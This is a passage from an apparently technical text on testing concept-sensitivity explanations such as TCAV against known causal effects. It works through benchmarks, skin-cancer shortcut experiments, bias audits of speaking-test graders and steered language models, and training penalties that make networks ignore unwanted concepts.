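Researchers often judge sensitivity results by whether they match common sense, but a match doesn't show that the results are right about the network. Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds, as most people would expect. A method that found red irrelevant to fire engines would be suspect. However, the network might recognise fire engines by their ladders, and a "red" vector that also partly represented "fire engine" would still give the expected answer. In the melanoma network described earlier, the clinical concepts got the scores a dermatologist would expect, although their vectors didn't represent those concepts.

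A better test uses an effect that is known independently of the explanation. Researchers can plant a cue in the training data and control how useful it is, or they can make pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept and compare the network's outputs. A planted cue shows what would have been useful for the network to learn, but only the paired inputs measure how it responds. FunnyBirds, Elements and the altered tissue images from earlier sections all use some form of these methods.

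### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined a standard for such comparisons. If f(x) = h(g(x)) is the output of the whole network and C is 1 when the concept is present, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over inputs. The "do" means setting the concept while leaving everything else alone, rather than selecting inputs that already have it.

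The distinction matters when concepts occur together. Goyal and colleagues imagine training photos in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. For example, 90% of photos with cars might contain a bicycle, compared with 10% of photos without cars. A network that detects bicycles perfectly and ignores cars would have an average bicycle output of 0.9 on photos with cars and 0.1 on the rest. The difference is 0.8, but editing the cars out of the photos would not change the output, so the causal effect of cars is zero.

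The effect also depends on how researchers change the concept. Pasting the same car into every photo is a different intervention from photographing the street with a car in it. Some concepts exclude each other, so researchers can't change one and keep the other fixed. When real pairs are unavailable, Goyal and colleagues generate them with a network trained to produce images with chosen concepts. They warn that this network can pick up the same correlations, and might add a car when the intended concept is a bicycle.

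For a pair with activations a and a′, the true effect is h(a′) − h(a). Two other numbers help locate an error. The first is the gradient times the actual change in activations, ∇h(a)·(a′ − a), and the second is the sensitivity times the change along v, S(x) × (a′ − a)·v. The table shows these values for two examples from earlier sections.

| Example | True effect | Gradient × real movement | Sensitivity × movement along v |
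|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor layer, classifier vector | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| ReLU network, step of 1 along v | +2.2 | +4.2 | +4.2 |

In the distractor layer, the gradient predicts the effect correctly and the error comes from the vector. In the ReLU network, the vector is right, but the slope changes farther along it. If the vector and the slope are both right for every input and the class result is still misleading, the error comes from how the per-input results are summarized.

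Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on images of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. When colour and orientation were unrelated, colour had no causal effect and TCAV assigned it no importance. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, recolouring a bar still did not change the network's prediction, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

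The correlation may have misled TCAV, and it could easily have done so through the concept vector. Suppose a layer has one value for colour (1 for green) and one for orientation (1 for vertical), and the head uses only orientation. If the analyst takes examples from the biased images, 90% of the green bars are vertical but only 10% of the red ones are. The difference of means is then (1, 0.8), so every image has a positive sensitivity to green. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in each colour, the vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is zero. A classifier trained on the biased examples could also find (1, 0), because colour alone separates them, but it would put some weight on orientation if the colour value were noisy.

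The test is whether the concept has any effect, and the summary score could also produce a false alarm, because a tiny positive slope in every image is enough for a score of 1.0. A network that gives its answer a probability near 1 could have such a slope in its logit with no visible change in its prediction. The score alone can't show whether a false alarm came from this or from a bad vector.

### Captions in photos

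Kim and colleagues ran an earlier test with a planted cue, a caption written in each photo of a zebra, cab or cucumber. With no noise, the caption always named the right class. At a noise level of 0.3, each photo had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. Each network could learn to rely on the photo, the caption or both.

To estimate whether a network used the image or the caption, the researchers tested it on photos without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network evidently didn't need the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for image and caption concepts. The image vectors came from photos of each class, and the caption vectors from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

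For cabs, accuracy without captions suggested that all four networks relied more on the photo than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the photo was high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy on photos without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the photo. The scores were therefore roughly right about which concept mattered more and which networks relied more on the photo. The test provides little evidence about whether the size of the scores is right, because accuracy and TCAV scores have different units.

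The true effect in this experiment is also known only approximately, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A network that could recognise a cab from either the image or the caption would do well without captions, even if the caption decided the answer whenever both were present. Putting the word "zebra" on a photo of a cab and measuring the change in the logits would test the caption's effect directly. The concepts were also fairly easy. A vector fitted to photos of cabs probably points towards whatever the network uses to recognise cabs, so a high score for the class "cab" is unsurprising. The success shows that the vector, the slope and the summary can work together when the concepts are this distinct.

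Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps on 50 people recruited online. Each person saw maps from only one of two networks, one trained with perfectly accurate captions and the other with completely random ones. Each person did six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four photos with their maps and rated how important the photo and the caption were to the network, and how confident they felt.

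People using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

This is good evidence against using those maps to compare two concepts, but it doesn't show that people read TCAV scores better, because nobody in the study saw any. The study compared people's readings of the maps with scores that the researchers computed and read themselves. People would probably have found scores for "caption" and "photo" easier to compare, but they might also have trusted incorrect scores. Testing this would have required a second group who saw the scores.

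### Edited restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) compared several concept methods on pairs of texts. The researchers started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. The aspects were food, service, noise and ambiance, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. One example changes "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and leaves the mention of a rude waiter as it was. Five people labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts.

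They trained language models to predict the overall rating, from one to five stars. The true effect of an edit is the change in the model's five class probabilities. In BERT, turning negative comments about food into positive ones raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star increase in human ratings. For noise, the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. The models clearly responded to these aspects, so a good explanation should detect their effects.

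The edits weren't perfect. In one pair of edits of the same review, the one meant to criticise the ambiance used the word "hated", while the one meant to leave the ambiance out used "loved". People rated them one star and five stars respectively, so the edits differed in overall opinion as well as in whether they mentioned the ambiance. Still, 99% of the edits had the intended aspect label according to most of the labellers.

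The version of TCAV in this comparison drops the count of positive signs. For each review, Abraham and colleagues computed the raw sensitivity of each of the five logits, then applied the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They compared it with these methods:

- a matched review, which finds another real review with the desired aspect labels and subtracts the model's outputs;
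- an average difference between the outputs for reviews with each label;
- S-Learner, a regression that predicts the model's output from the aspect labels;
- INLP, which erases the linear information about an aspect from the activation and reruns the head;
- CausaLM, which trains a copy of the model to lose the aspect;
- ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts.

The table shows the errors for BERT. The direction error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and true changes, so 1 means the changes are unrelated and 2 means they are opposite. The size error compares only the lengths of the two changes, and the combined error is the distance between the changes themselves.

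| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matched review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Average difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

TCAV did no better than chance on direction. This held for all four models and for simpler versions of the task with two or three classes, where its direction error was always between 0.99 and 1.02.

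TCAV's combined error looks reasonably good, but probably only because its predictions were close to zero. If a method always predicted no change, its size error and combined error would both equal the average length of the true change. TCAV's two errors were similar, at 0.78 and 0.82 respectively. Its near-zero predictions may also explain why its size error was better than chance with two classes and mostly worse with five, a pattern that Abraham and colleagues noted but did not explain. The true changes were smaller on average in the two-class task, so predicting almost no change produced a smaller error.

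Much of the failure seems to come from the vector, which separated reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, whereas many of the edits turned a negative comment into a positive one. Mentioning the food has no consistent effect on the rating. Removing a comment about food raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.00 star if the comment was negative and lowered it by 0.82 if it was positive.

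TCAV also had less information than some of the other methods, because it wasn't given the direction of the edit. INLP wasn't given it either, yet it had the lowest direction error for BERT. INLP moves each activation by an amount that depends on the review's existing content, while the derivative always refers to a step in the same direction along v. This is the difference between contribution and sensitivity described earlier. But INLP was also unreliable, with a direction error of 1.00 for GPT-2.

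Another mismatch was that the true effects were changes in probability, while the sensitivities were slopes of logits, which can all rise together without changing the probabilities. Using tanh to convert these slopes to effects also doesn't account for how far an edit moves the activation.

The comparison is therefore a good reason not to use raw sensitivities as estimates of causal effects, but a poor test of whether derivatives can estimate them. It also didn't test the TCAV score for a class. A better version would fit the vector to positive and negative comments about food, with the other aspects matched. It would then differentiate the probabilities and multiply the result by the typical distance between the two groups, with a minus sign for edits from positive to negative. If this also failed, curvature in the head would be a more plausible cause.

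### A successor for newer language models

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that *CEBaB* has become too simple for current language models. Its reviews are short, it covers only four concepts, and its human edits only approximate the change the real process would have produced. Their replacement has three data sets, on detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence.

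They start with an explicit model of how the data are generated, in which each concept depends on certain other concepts and on random noise. A language model then writes a text from the concept values, a template and an invented author's persona. To make a pair, they change one concept, keep all the noise fixed, update every concept that depends on the changed one, and have the language model write the text again. The language model writes without random sampling, so the difference between the two texts comes entirely from the intervention. The pairs are exact for this artificial process, but not necessarily for real CVs.

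The measured effect of a concept in these data can include the effects of other attributes that depend on it. If work experience depends on education, for example, changing a candidate's education also changes the experience in the new CV, and the measured effect covers both changes. A derivative along an "education" vector fitted with experience held constant would leave out the effect of the change in experience, so the two numbers could differ even if both were correct.

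Besides the distance from the true effect, Toker and colleagues measure order-faithfulness. For each output class and each pair of changes to the same text, they test whether the explanation ranks the two changes in the same order as their true effects. Guessing would be right about half the time. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't affect the result, so this measure suits sensitivities better than the errors in effect size used in *CEBaB*. It would still penalise sensitivities if one concept moves the activation much further than another, because unit vectors discard that distance.

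They tested methods that erase concepts, generate new texts, match existing texts or assign scores to concepts. They put TCAV in the last group. Matching with the internal representations of a model trained on the same data set did best overall, but left a lot of room for improvement. A simple form of matching had also done well on the restaurant reviews.

The five models they explained responded differently to the interventions. The outputs of models trained on the data changed in line with the true effects, while those of some general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, hardly changed when demographic concepts did. Toker and colleagues suggest that the developers may have removed this sensitivity through training. Near-zero effects are a problem for a ranking measure because tiny differences then determine which concept should come first. Computing derivatives also requires access to a model's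 activations and gradients, which some developers don't provide, whereas comparing pairs of texts requires only the model's outputs.

### Separating correlated concepts

If most melanoma photos in a collection show a microscope lens, a "microscope" vector fitted to that collection will also point partly towards melanoma. The melanoma logit will then seem sensitive to microscopes, even if the network doesn't use them. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) attribute this to analysing concepts one at a time.

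ICON analyses all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome that the network predicts. For each layer, it:

1. finds the direction in activation space and the weighted mix of concepts that vary together most strongly;
2. removes what this pair accounts for and repeats the search, until a new pair adds less than 1%;
3. predicts the activation's position along each direction from the concepts, adding them one at a time from the largest weight to the smallest;
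4. credits each concept with the extra variance it explains when it enters.

The results are shares of the layer's variance. Together with the share that no concept explains, they add up to 1.

Suppose microscopes explain 80% of the variance along one direction, and timestamps have a correlation of 0.6 with microscopes but no influence of their own. Analysed alone, timestamps would explain 0.6² × 80%, or about 29%. If the analysis accounts for microscopes first, timestamps add nothing. The order matters because correlated concepts share variance, and the data don't determine which concept it belongs to. Assigning the shared variance to the stronger concept is a convention that reduces false alarms, but it could hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

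ICON also differs from the derivative in that it measures how much of a layer's variation is associated with a concept, without using the head. In a hidden layer, a strong association is evidence that the network encodes the concept. To test whether the network also uses it, Rane and colleagues follow the concept through the layers to the logit, since a concept that the network ignores should fade along the way.

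The first test of ICON used small artificial images, 90 networks and a pool of 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the image. A concept's true effect was the share of a layer's variance that came from intervening on that concept. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In the last two hidden layers, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22. The best of the seven other methods, which included both derivative-based scores (one with a classifier vector and one with a difference of means), had errors of 0.52 and 0.39.

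The true effect isn't a fair standard for a derivative here. Thirteen of the concepts appeared in the image but had no bearing on the outcome. They made up 72% to 84% of the true importance in the earlier of the two layers and only 1% to 2% at the logit. A perfect measure of what the network uses would give them almost no importance in either layer, and would get a large error as a result. Rane and colleagues caution that part of the error for concept vectors comes from the difference in scales. The mismatch may not explain all of the error. The two concepts that affected both the image and the outcome, along with the concepts that were merely correlated with something in the image, accounted for 65% to 79% of the error for every other method. The correlated concepts had no true importance, so any share they received was a false alarm.

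The skin-cancer tests are more informative. Rane and colleagues made ten versions of the training data, with a microscope lens pasted into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a VGG16 on each. The most affected network was 7.0 percentage points more accurate when it could use the lens. On a fixed set of test images, ICON's share for the microscope at the logits rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks. This tests whether ICON ranks the networks correctly.

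Two other tests checked for false alarms. The first used the network that had never seen a pasted microscope and varied only the test images, so that the correlation between microscopes and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the microscope stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while both derivative-based scores stayed high and fluctuated. The second measured the scores for timestamps, which no network had seen in training, in a network that relied partly on microscopes. ICON's share again stayed below 1%. The difference-of-means score was about 9%, and the classifier score varied between 0.5% and 11%. For comparison, an equal division among the 18 concepts and classes would give each 5.6%.

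The true effect in these two tests is an assumption. A network that has never seen a microscope lens hasn't learned it as a shortcut, but a dark ring around the image might still change its logits. Pasting the lens into the same photos and comparing the logits would show whether it does. The drift is harder to explain away, because the network stayed the same while its estimated sensitivity changed with the correlations in the test images, which points to a problem with the vector.

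The summary may also have contributed. To put TCAV scores on the same scale as the others, Rane and colleagues used their distance from 0.5, divided by 0.5. This discards the sign, so the tests can't show whether the derivative's sign was correct. Where the head is linear, as it usually is from the last hidden layer onwards, every TCAV score is 0 or 1, and both become 1, even for meaningless concepts. The reported scores varied, so this can't be the whole explanation, but comparing the sensitivities directly would have tested the derivative better.

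ICON also has a weakness that these experiments did not test. For the networks that relied on microscopes, Rane and colleagues used images in which the correlation between microscopes and melanoma was only 0.30. If nearly every melanoma photo had a microscope, ICON might attribute the microscopes' effect on the output to melanoma and miss the shortcut.

The brain scans had no planted cue, so ICON was compared only with probes, and its results were checked by other means. One network separated binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a probe also pointed to body mass index and past addiction. After the network was retrained on a sample in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This retraining tests whether the original network depended on sex, but it doesn't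 measure the effect of sex on any single prediction.

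## Explaining and auditing predictions in practice

People who use a network usually want an explanation in words, such as "it called this a zebra because of the stripes" or "the grader favours Dutch speakers". A sensitivity alone is rarely enough evidence for such an explanation, and the cases below differ mainly in how much other evidence the researchers collected.

### From a number to a sentence

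Suppose a network gives a photo a probability of 0.7 for "zebra" and 0.3 for "horse". To explain why it ranks zebra higher, we can differentiate the zebra logit minus the horse logit, which is 0.85 here. If the slope along the "striped" vector is +0.8, a small step along that vector increases zebra's lead over horse.

That doesn't yet mean that stripes decided the prediction. Suppose striped and plain animals typically lie 2 units apart along the vector. From the slope, we expect a step of 2 units backwards to lower the difference by 1.6. When we rerun the head after that step, the difference falls by 1.3, to −0.45, which gives zebra a probability of 0.39. Removing a typical amount of "striped" from this layer therefore changes the prediction to horse. To claim that removing the stripes from the photo would do the same, we would also need evidence that the vector represents stripes, ideally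 from a copy of the photo with the stripes edited out.

| Result | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sensitivity for one photo | A small step along the vector raises this photo's zebra logit | The network recognised the zebra by its stripes |
| TCAV score of 0.9 | A small step along the vector raises the zebra logit for 90% of these zebra photos | Stripes matter a lot for zebras |
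| Positive sensitivity to an attribute that should be irrelevant | The output rises along a direction that separates these two groups | The network treats one group unfairly |
| Different output after an edit to the input | This edit changed this output by this amount | The network responds to the concept in whatever form it appears |

### Gender and race in ImageNet classifiers

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested whether two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, were sensitive to concepts that were not among their classes, including gender and race. They took concept photos from existing collections and a search engine, then computed relative TCAV scores in every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3.

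Tests with concept vectors confirmed that stripes mattered for the class "zebra". They also showed that "female" was highly relevant to "apron" and that one race was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball". The ping-pong ball result agreed with a 2017 study by Stock and Cisse. "Arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts did, which matched earlier computer-generated images of dumbbells with an arm attached.

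These vectors passed the significance test, but that test can't show what a vector stands for. Photos of women may differ from the comparison photos in clothing, pose and setting, and the apron logit could respond to any of these. The result is evidence that, for most apron photos, a small step towards the "female" examples raises the apron logit. It doesn't show that the network fails to recognise aprons on men, which would have to be tested with photos of men in aprons.

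Kim and colleagues also observed that the race signal grew stronger towards the output, while textures influenced predictions in earlier layers. The growth may not mean a larger effect. The head after the last convolutional block is linear in both networks, so even a tiny effect with a consistent sign produces a score of 1.

### Over-grading in a retinopathy model

The same paper examined a network that uses photos of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors look for different signs at different grades, so the researchers fitted vectors for signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment, and discussed the results with a doctor.

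For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm abbreviated as HMA, which is more common at grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as 2, and Kim and colleagues considered the high score consistent with this error. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

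The score doesn't explain the error, though. By the usual definition, a high score for grade 1 means that HMA raises the grade-1 logit, but the network over-grades when the grade-2 logit is higher than the grade-1 logit. Suppose the grade-1 logit has a slope of 0.5 along HMA. If the grade-2 logit has a slope of 1.2, more HMA pushes the network towards grade 2. If that slope is 0.1, more HMA favours grade 1. The TCAV score for grade 1 is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the grade-2 slope.

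The doctor's proposal could even backfire. HMA has a slope of 0.5 for grade 1 and 1.2 for grade 2, so it favours grade 2 by 0.7. Reducing the grade-1 slope to zero would increase this difference to 1.2, and the network would probably over-grade more often. A better test would compute the slope of the grade-2 logit minus the grade-1 logit for the mild cases that the network got wrong. The vectors would need checking too, since vectors in the melanoma network produced medically plausible scores without representing their concepts.

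### First language and scores in speaking tests

Automatic graders now mark spoken English in tests that affect immigration and employment. In an August 2026 study, Labroo and colleagues tested whether two graders were sensitive to a speaker's first language, gender or age. One grader uses BERT to score a transcript. The other uses Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and also receives the recording, so it could respond to accent and pitch. Both predict a single score, which the researchers differentiated directly.

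They fitted classifier vectors to data from 1,657 people who had taken a business English test, which human examiners scored from 0 to 6. They discarded any vector whose classifier put almost everyone in the same group. Among first languages, only Dutch and Gujarati had usable vectors in both BERT layers. To check the method, they also fitted vectors for proficiency, which ought to affect the score.

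The table gives the average cosine between each vector and the gradient of the predicted score. The study reports 1 minus this cosine, so a value of 1 there means no sensitivity. The last row gives the typical size of the cosine for a random direction.

| Concept | Difference in examiners' scores | BERT, 600 values | BERT, 20 values | Whisper, 2,048 values | Whisper, 64 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
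| Basic level (A2) or above | +2.51 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Dutch | +0.82 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gujarati | −0.45 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Female | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Aged 30 or under | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Random direction | | ±0.04 | ±0.22 | ±0.02 | ±0.13 |

Among attributes that should be irrelevant, Dutch gave the clearest result, 0.48 in BERT's 20-value layer. But examiners also gave Dutch speakers marks that were 0.82 higher on average, and Labroo and colleagues warn that sensitivity to a concept doesn't imply unfairness when the concept correlates with proficiency.

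The problem is especially clear in this layer because the head after it is linear. Sensitivity along a difference-of-means vector would then reflect only the difference between the two groups' average predicted scores, so even a grader that agreed perfectly with the examiners would have a positive sensitivity to "Dutch". The classifier vectors in this study may not behave exactly the same way, but they have the same confounder. A fairer test would fit the vector to Dutch and other speakers with the same examiner marks, or check whether the grader overestimates Dutch speakers' marks more than other speakers'.

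Labroo and colleagues also mention a very slight sensitivity against female speakers in the same layer, which a difference in examiners' marks can't explain. The cosine of −0.11 is half the typical size for a random direction, and the classifier that produced the vector was right only 52% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of bias.

In Whisper's 2,048-value layer, the classifiers recognised gender with 85% accuracy and Dutch speakers with 89%, yet the score had little sensitivity to either. The researchers conclude that encoding an attribute is not evidence of bias on its own. That conclusion is sound, but the accuracies were measured on the same speakers used to fit the classifiers. Because there were more activation values than speakers, some of the accuracy may come from overfitting, and an overfitted vector could show low sensitivity because its direction is nearly random.

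The researchers repeated the analysis on a second collection of recordings. BERT's sensitivity to proficiency again rose towards the output, and Whisper's sensitivity to gender was again close to zero. BERT had no usable gender vector for this collection.

Labroo and colleagues also tried fitting classifiers to the features of a sparse autoencoder and mapping the resulting vectors back to the original layer. The concepts became easier to recognise, but most of the larger sensitivities shrank. In BERT's 20-value layer, the cosine for Dutch fell from 0.48 to 0.08. They attribute this to a loss of information that matters to the score. The cosine for basic proficiency also fell, from 0.54 to 0.33, which supports their explanation. For Dutch, however, the smaller number might be more accurate if the original vector partly represented proficiency.

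### Steering a language model through decisions

An auditor can also estimate sensitivity by steering the model and fitting a line to its outputs. Cyberey and colleagues use the scaled steps described earlier, so that t = −1 and t = 1 reach the two ends of the concept's range in the model, such as masculine and feminine. They record the output y(t) for 11 values of t in this range. For evenly spaced steps centred on zero, the slope of the fitted line is

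slope = Σ t·y(t) / Σ t²

The fitted slope equals the directional derivative along the scaled vector if the output changes linearly. Otherwise, it gives the average trend over the range. Cyberey and colleagues argue that removing the activation's existing component along the vector before steering leaves the slope unchanged, but this is also true only if the output changes linearly. Fitting one line to many inputs also averages their slopes, so opposite effects on different people can cancel out.

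They simulated four kinds of decision:

- a criminal court's verdict, and its choice between life imprisonment and death, based on a quotation from the defendant;
- a bank's assessment of credit risk;
- a university's decision to admit an applicant;
- a diagnosis in a medical exam question.

The researchers audited race in the court cases, gender in the credit cases, and both in the other two. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and versions of similar models specialised for law, finance or medicine. For comparison, they also changed the input text, for example by stating the applicant's gender. On admissions and medical questions, the differences were mostly below one percentage point with both methods, so steering doesn't always show a large effect.

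The credit results differed more. The table shows, in percentage points, how being female rather than male changes the predicted probability of "bad credit". The two steering columns use vectors from different collections of text.

| Model | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Gender stated in text | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
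| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

Stating the gender suggested that Llama had almost no bias and that the finance model was biased against women, whereas steering suggested that both were biased against men. To find out which method was misleading, Cyberey and colleagues removed the stated gender and added first names. The more common a name was among girls, the further it lay towards the feminine end of the vector, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82, which is good evidence that the vector tracks gender. In all four models, names given almost exclusively to one sex produced effects in the same direction as steering.

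This is a strong check on the direction of the bias, because it changes the text and doesn't rely on steering. The evidence about the size of the bias is weaker. When the researchers included names for which up to 10% of bearers are of the other sex, Llama's effect fell from −4.3 to −1.3, although most such names are still clearly masculine or feminine. The slope also measures the effect of one unit of t, while the full range from −1 to 1 covers two. Nobody knows how many units a word such as "female" corresponds to, so a larger effect from steering may partly reflect a larger change in the concept.

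The court results are harder to interpret. Steering towards "Black" raised the conviction rate in all four models, by 2 to 20 percentage points. Switching the quotation from White Mainstream English to African American Language changed the rate by less than 3 points, and stating that the speaker was Black lowered it by 6 to 15 points. The race vector came from text in the same two varieties of English, so it may partly represent informal writing. A second vector, from texts in which people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race, also raised conviction rates, but the effect for the legal model fell from 20 points to 5.

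One possible explanation is that these models have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and that steering bypasses this caution. Another is that steering creates activations that no real prompt would produce. The results support the claim that the models' verdicts depend on a direction associated with race, but not the claim that the models convict Black defendants more often, since the prompts that stated race had the opposite effect.

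Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering towards a gender altered how the models used other information about loan applicants. For the five most influential variables, such as credit history, they compared the share of the output's variance that each explained. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. This result is reassuring for these five variables, but the comparison can't detect unwanted changes in anything else.

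### Training a network to ignore a concept

The doctor in the retinopathy study wanted to change the model, and a sensitivity can be used for that too. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, add the squared sensitivity to the training loss:

L = classification loss + λ S(x)²

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the sensitivity penalizes positive and negative values equally. The layers up to the chosen one must stay fixed during this training. Otherwise, training could change the direction that represents the concept, and v would no longer describe it.

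With several classes, let S_k be the sensitivity of the logit for class k. The penalty becomes

λ (Σ_k m_k S_k)²

where the weights m_k determine which classes it affects. A weight of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest corrects only that class, so other classes can keep using the concept where it is legitimate. Setting every weight to 1 has a drawback. If two classes have sensitivities of +2 and −2, their sum is zero and the penalty disappears, even though the concept strongly favours the first class. Dreyer and colleagues found that choosing each weight randomly as 1 or −1 for every input works better. The cross terms then cancel on average, which leaves λ Σ_k S_k². In the example, this is 8λ.

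The correction depends heavily on the vector used in the penalty. In the distractor example, the activation was (s + d, d) and the head had weights (1, 2), so one unit of the concept s raised the logit by 1. If we ignore the classification loss, a penalty along the correct direction (1, 0) changes the weights to (0, 2), which removes the effect of s. A penalty along the classifier vector (1, −1) changes them to (1.5, 1.5). The measured sensitivity is then zero, but one unit of s raises the logit by 1.5, so the network relies on the concept more than before. After this kind of training, low sensitivity along the same vector doesn't show that the correction worked, so the network needs to be tested on inputs where the unwanted concept points to the wrong answer.

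Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on four biases:

- hidden messages in the pixel values of skin-lesion photos;
- extra brightness in X-rays of hands;
- timestamps on ImageNet photos;
- collars in photos of celebrities, which a network had learned to treat as a sign that the person wasn't blond.

In their heatmaps, the penalty reduced the networks' attention to these features more reliably than the alternatives did. One alternative, which penalises sensitivity to marked pixels, worked for timestamps and collars but tended to fail for brightness and hidden messages, which affect the whole image. Heatmaps are weaker evidence than accuracy, but the accuracy figures from Pahde and colleagues, given earlier, mostly agree with them when the penalty uses a difference-of-means vector.

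### An independent reproduction

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the penalty under harder conditions. All but one of their data sets had only 800 training images. In these, a misleading cue matched the class in 98% of cases, in both classes in the symmetric versions and in only one in the asymmetric versions. Each rare combination of class and cue had just 8 training images. They used the remaining data set, photos of ovarian follicles, in its original form.

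The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. The "automatic labels" column uses cue labels that the researchers obtained by grouping similar heatmaps. A dash means that the grouping didn't produce usable labels.

| Task and misleading cue | Before | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
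| Brightness of a square; background, symmetric | 51% | 80% | 87% |
| Brightness of a square; background, asymmetric | 68% | 92% | 90% |
| Smiling; watermark, symmetric | 51% | 69% | 57% |
| Smiling; watermark, asymmetric | 59% | 81% | – |
| Blond hair; gender, symmetric | 73% | 75% | – |
| Blond hair; gender, asymmetric | 76% | 79% | – |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast, symmetric | 55% | 81% | – |
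| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast, asymmetric | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Maturity of follicles; size | 73% | 80% | 69% |

With true labels, the penalty improved accuracy in eight of the nine tests and came second overall among five correction methods. It helped much less when the cue was gender, perhaps because a single direction represents gender less well than it represents brightness. The best method added edited images to the training data, but it had an advantage because a network trained on balanced data judged those images in place of a human expert.

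Delzer and Bender were concerned about how much the results changed with the source of the labels. For the symmetric squares, the automatic labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet accuracy differed by 7 percentage points. The way they chose the settings probably explains part of this difference. Each rare combination had only two validation images, so a single image could change the average accuracy by 12.5 points. They searched over layers, vector types and forms of the penalty, including one based on cosine similarity, and selecting on such a noisy measure can easily lead to poor settings. The table is therefore better evidence about the general approach under scarce data than about the squared penalty itself.

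### A checklist for reports

The earlier list covered what to report with a TCAV score. These cases suggest some additions for anyone who explains a prediction or audits a network:

- State which output you differentiated, and use the difference between two outputs if the question is why the network chose one over the other.
- Report how the concept and reference groups differ in the outcome itself, such as their average examiner marks.
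- Include a concept that should affect the output, and give the result for random directions in the same layer.
- For a fitted slope, give the range of steps, the units and a plot of the output.
- Change the input in more than one way, and report any results that disagree with the sensitivity.
- After a correction, report accuracy on examples where the unwanted cue is misleading, along with how many there were.
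- Name the vector's source in the conclusion: "a direction fitted to two varieties of English" is more accurate than "race".
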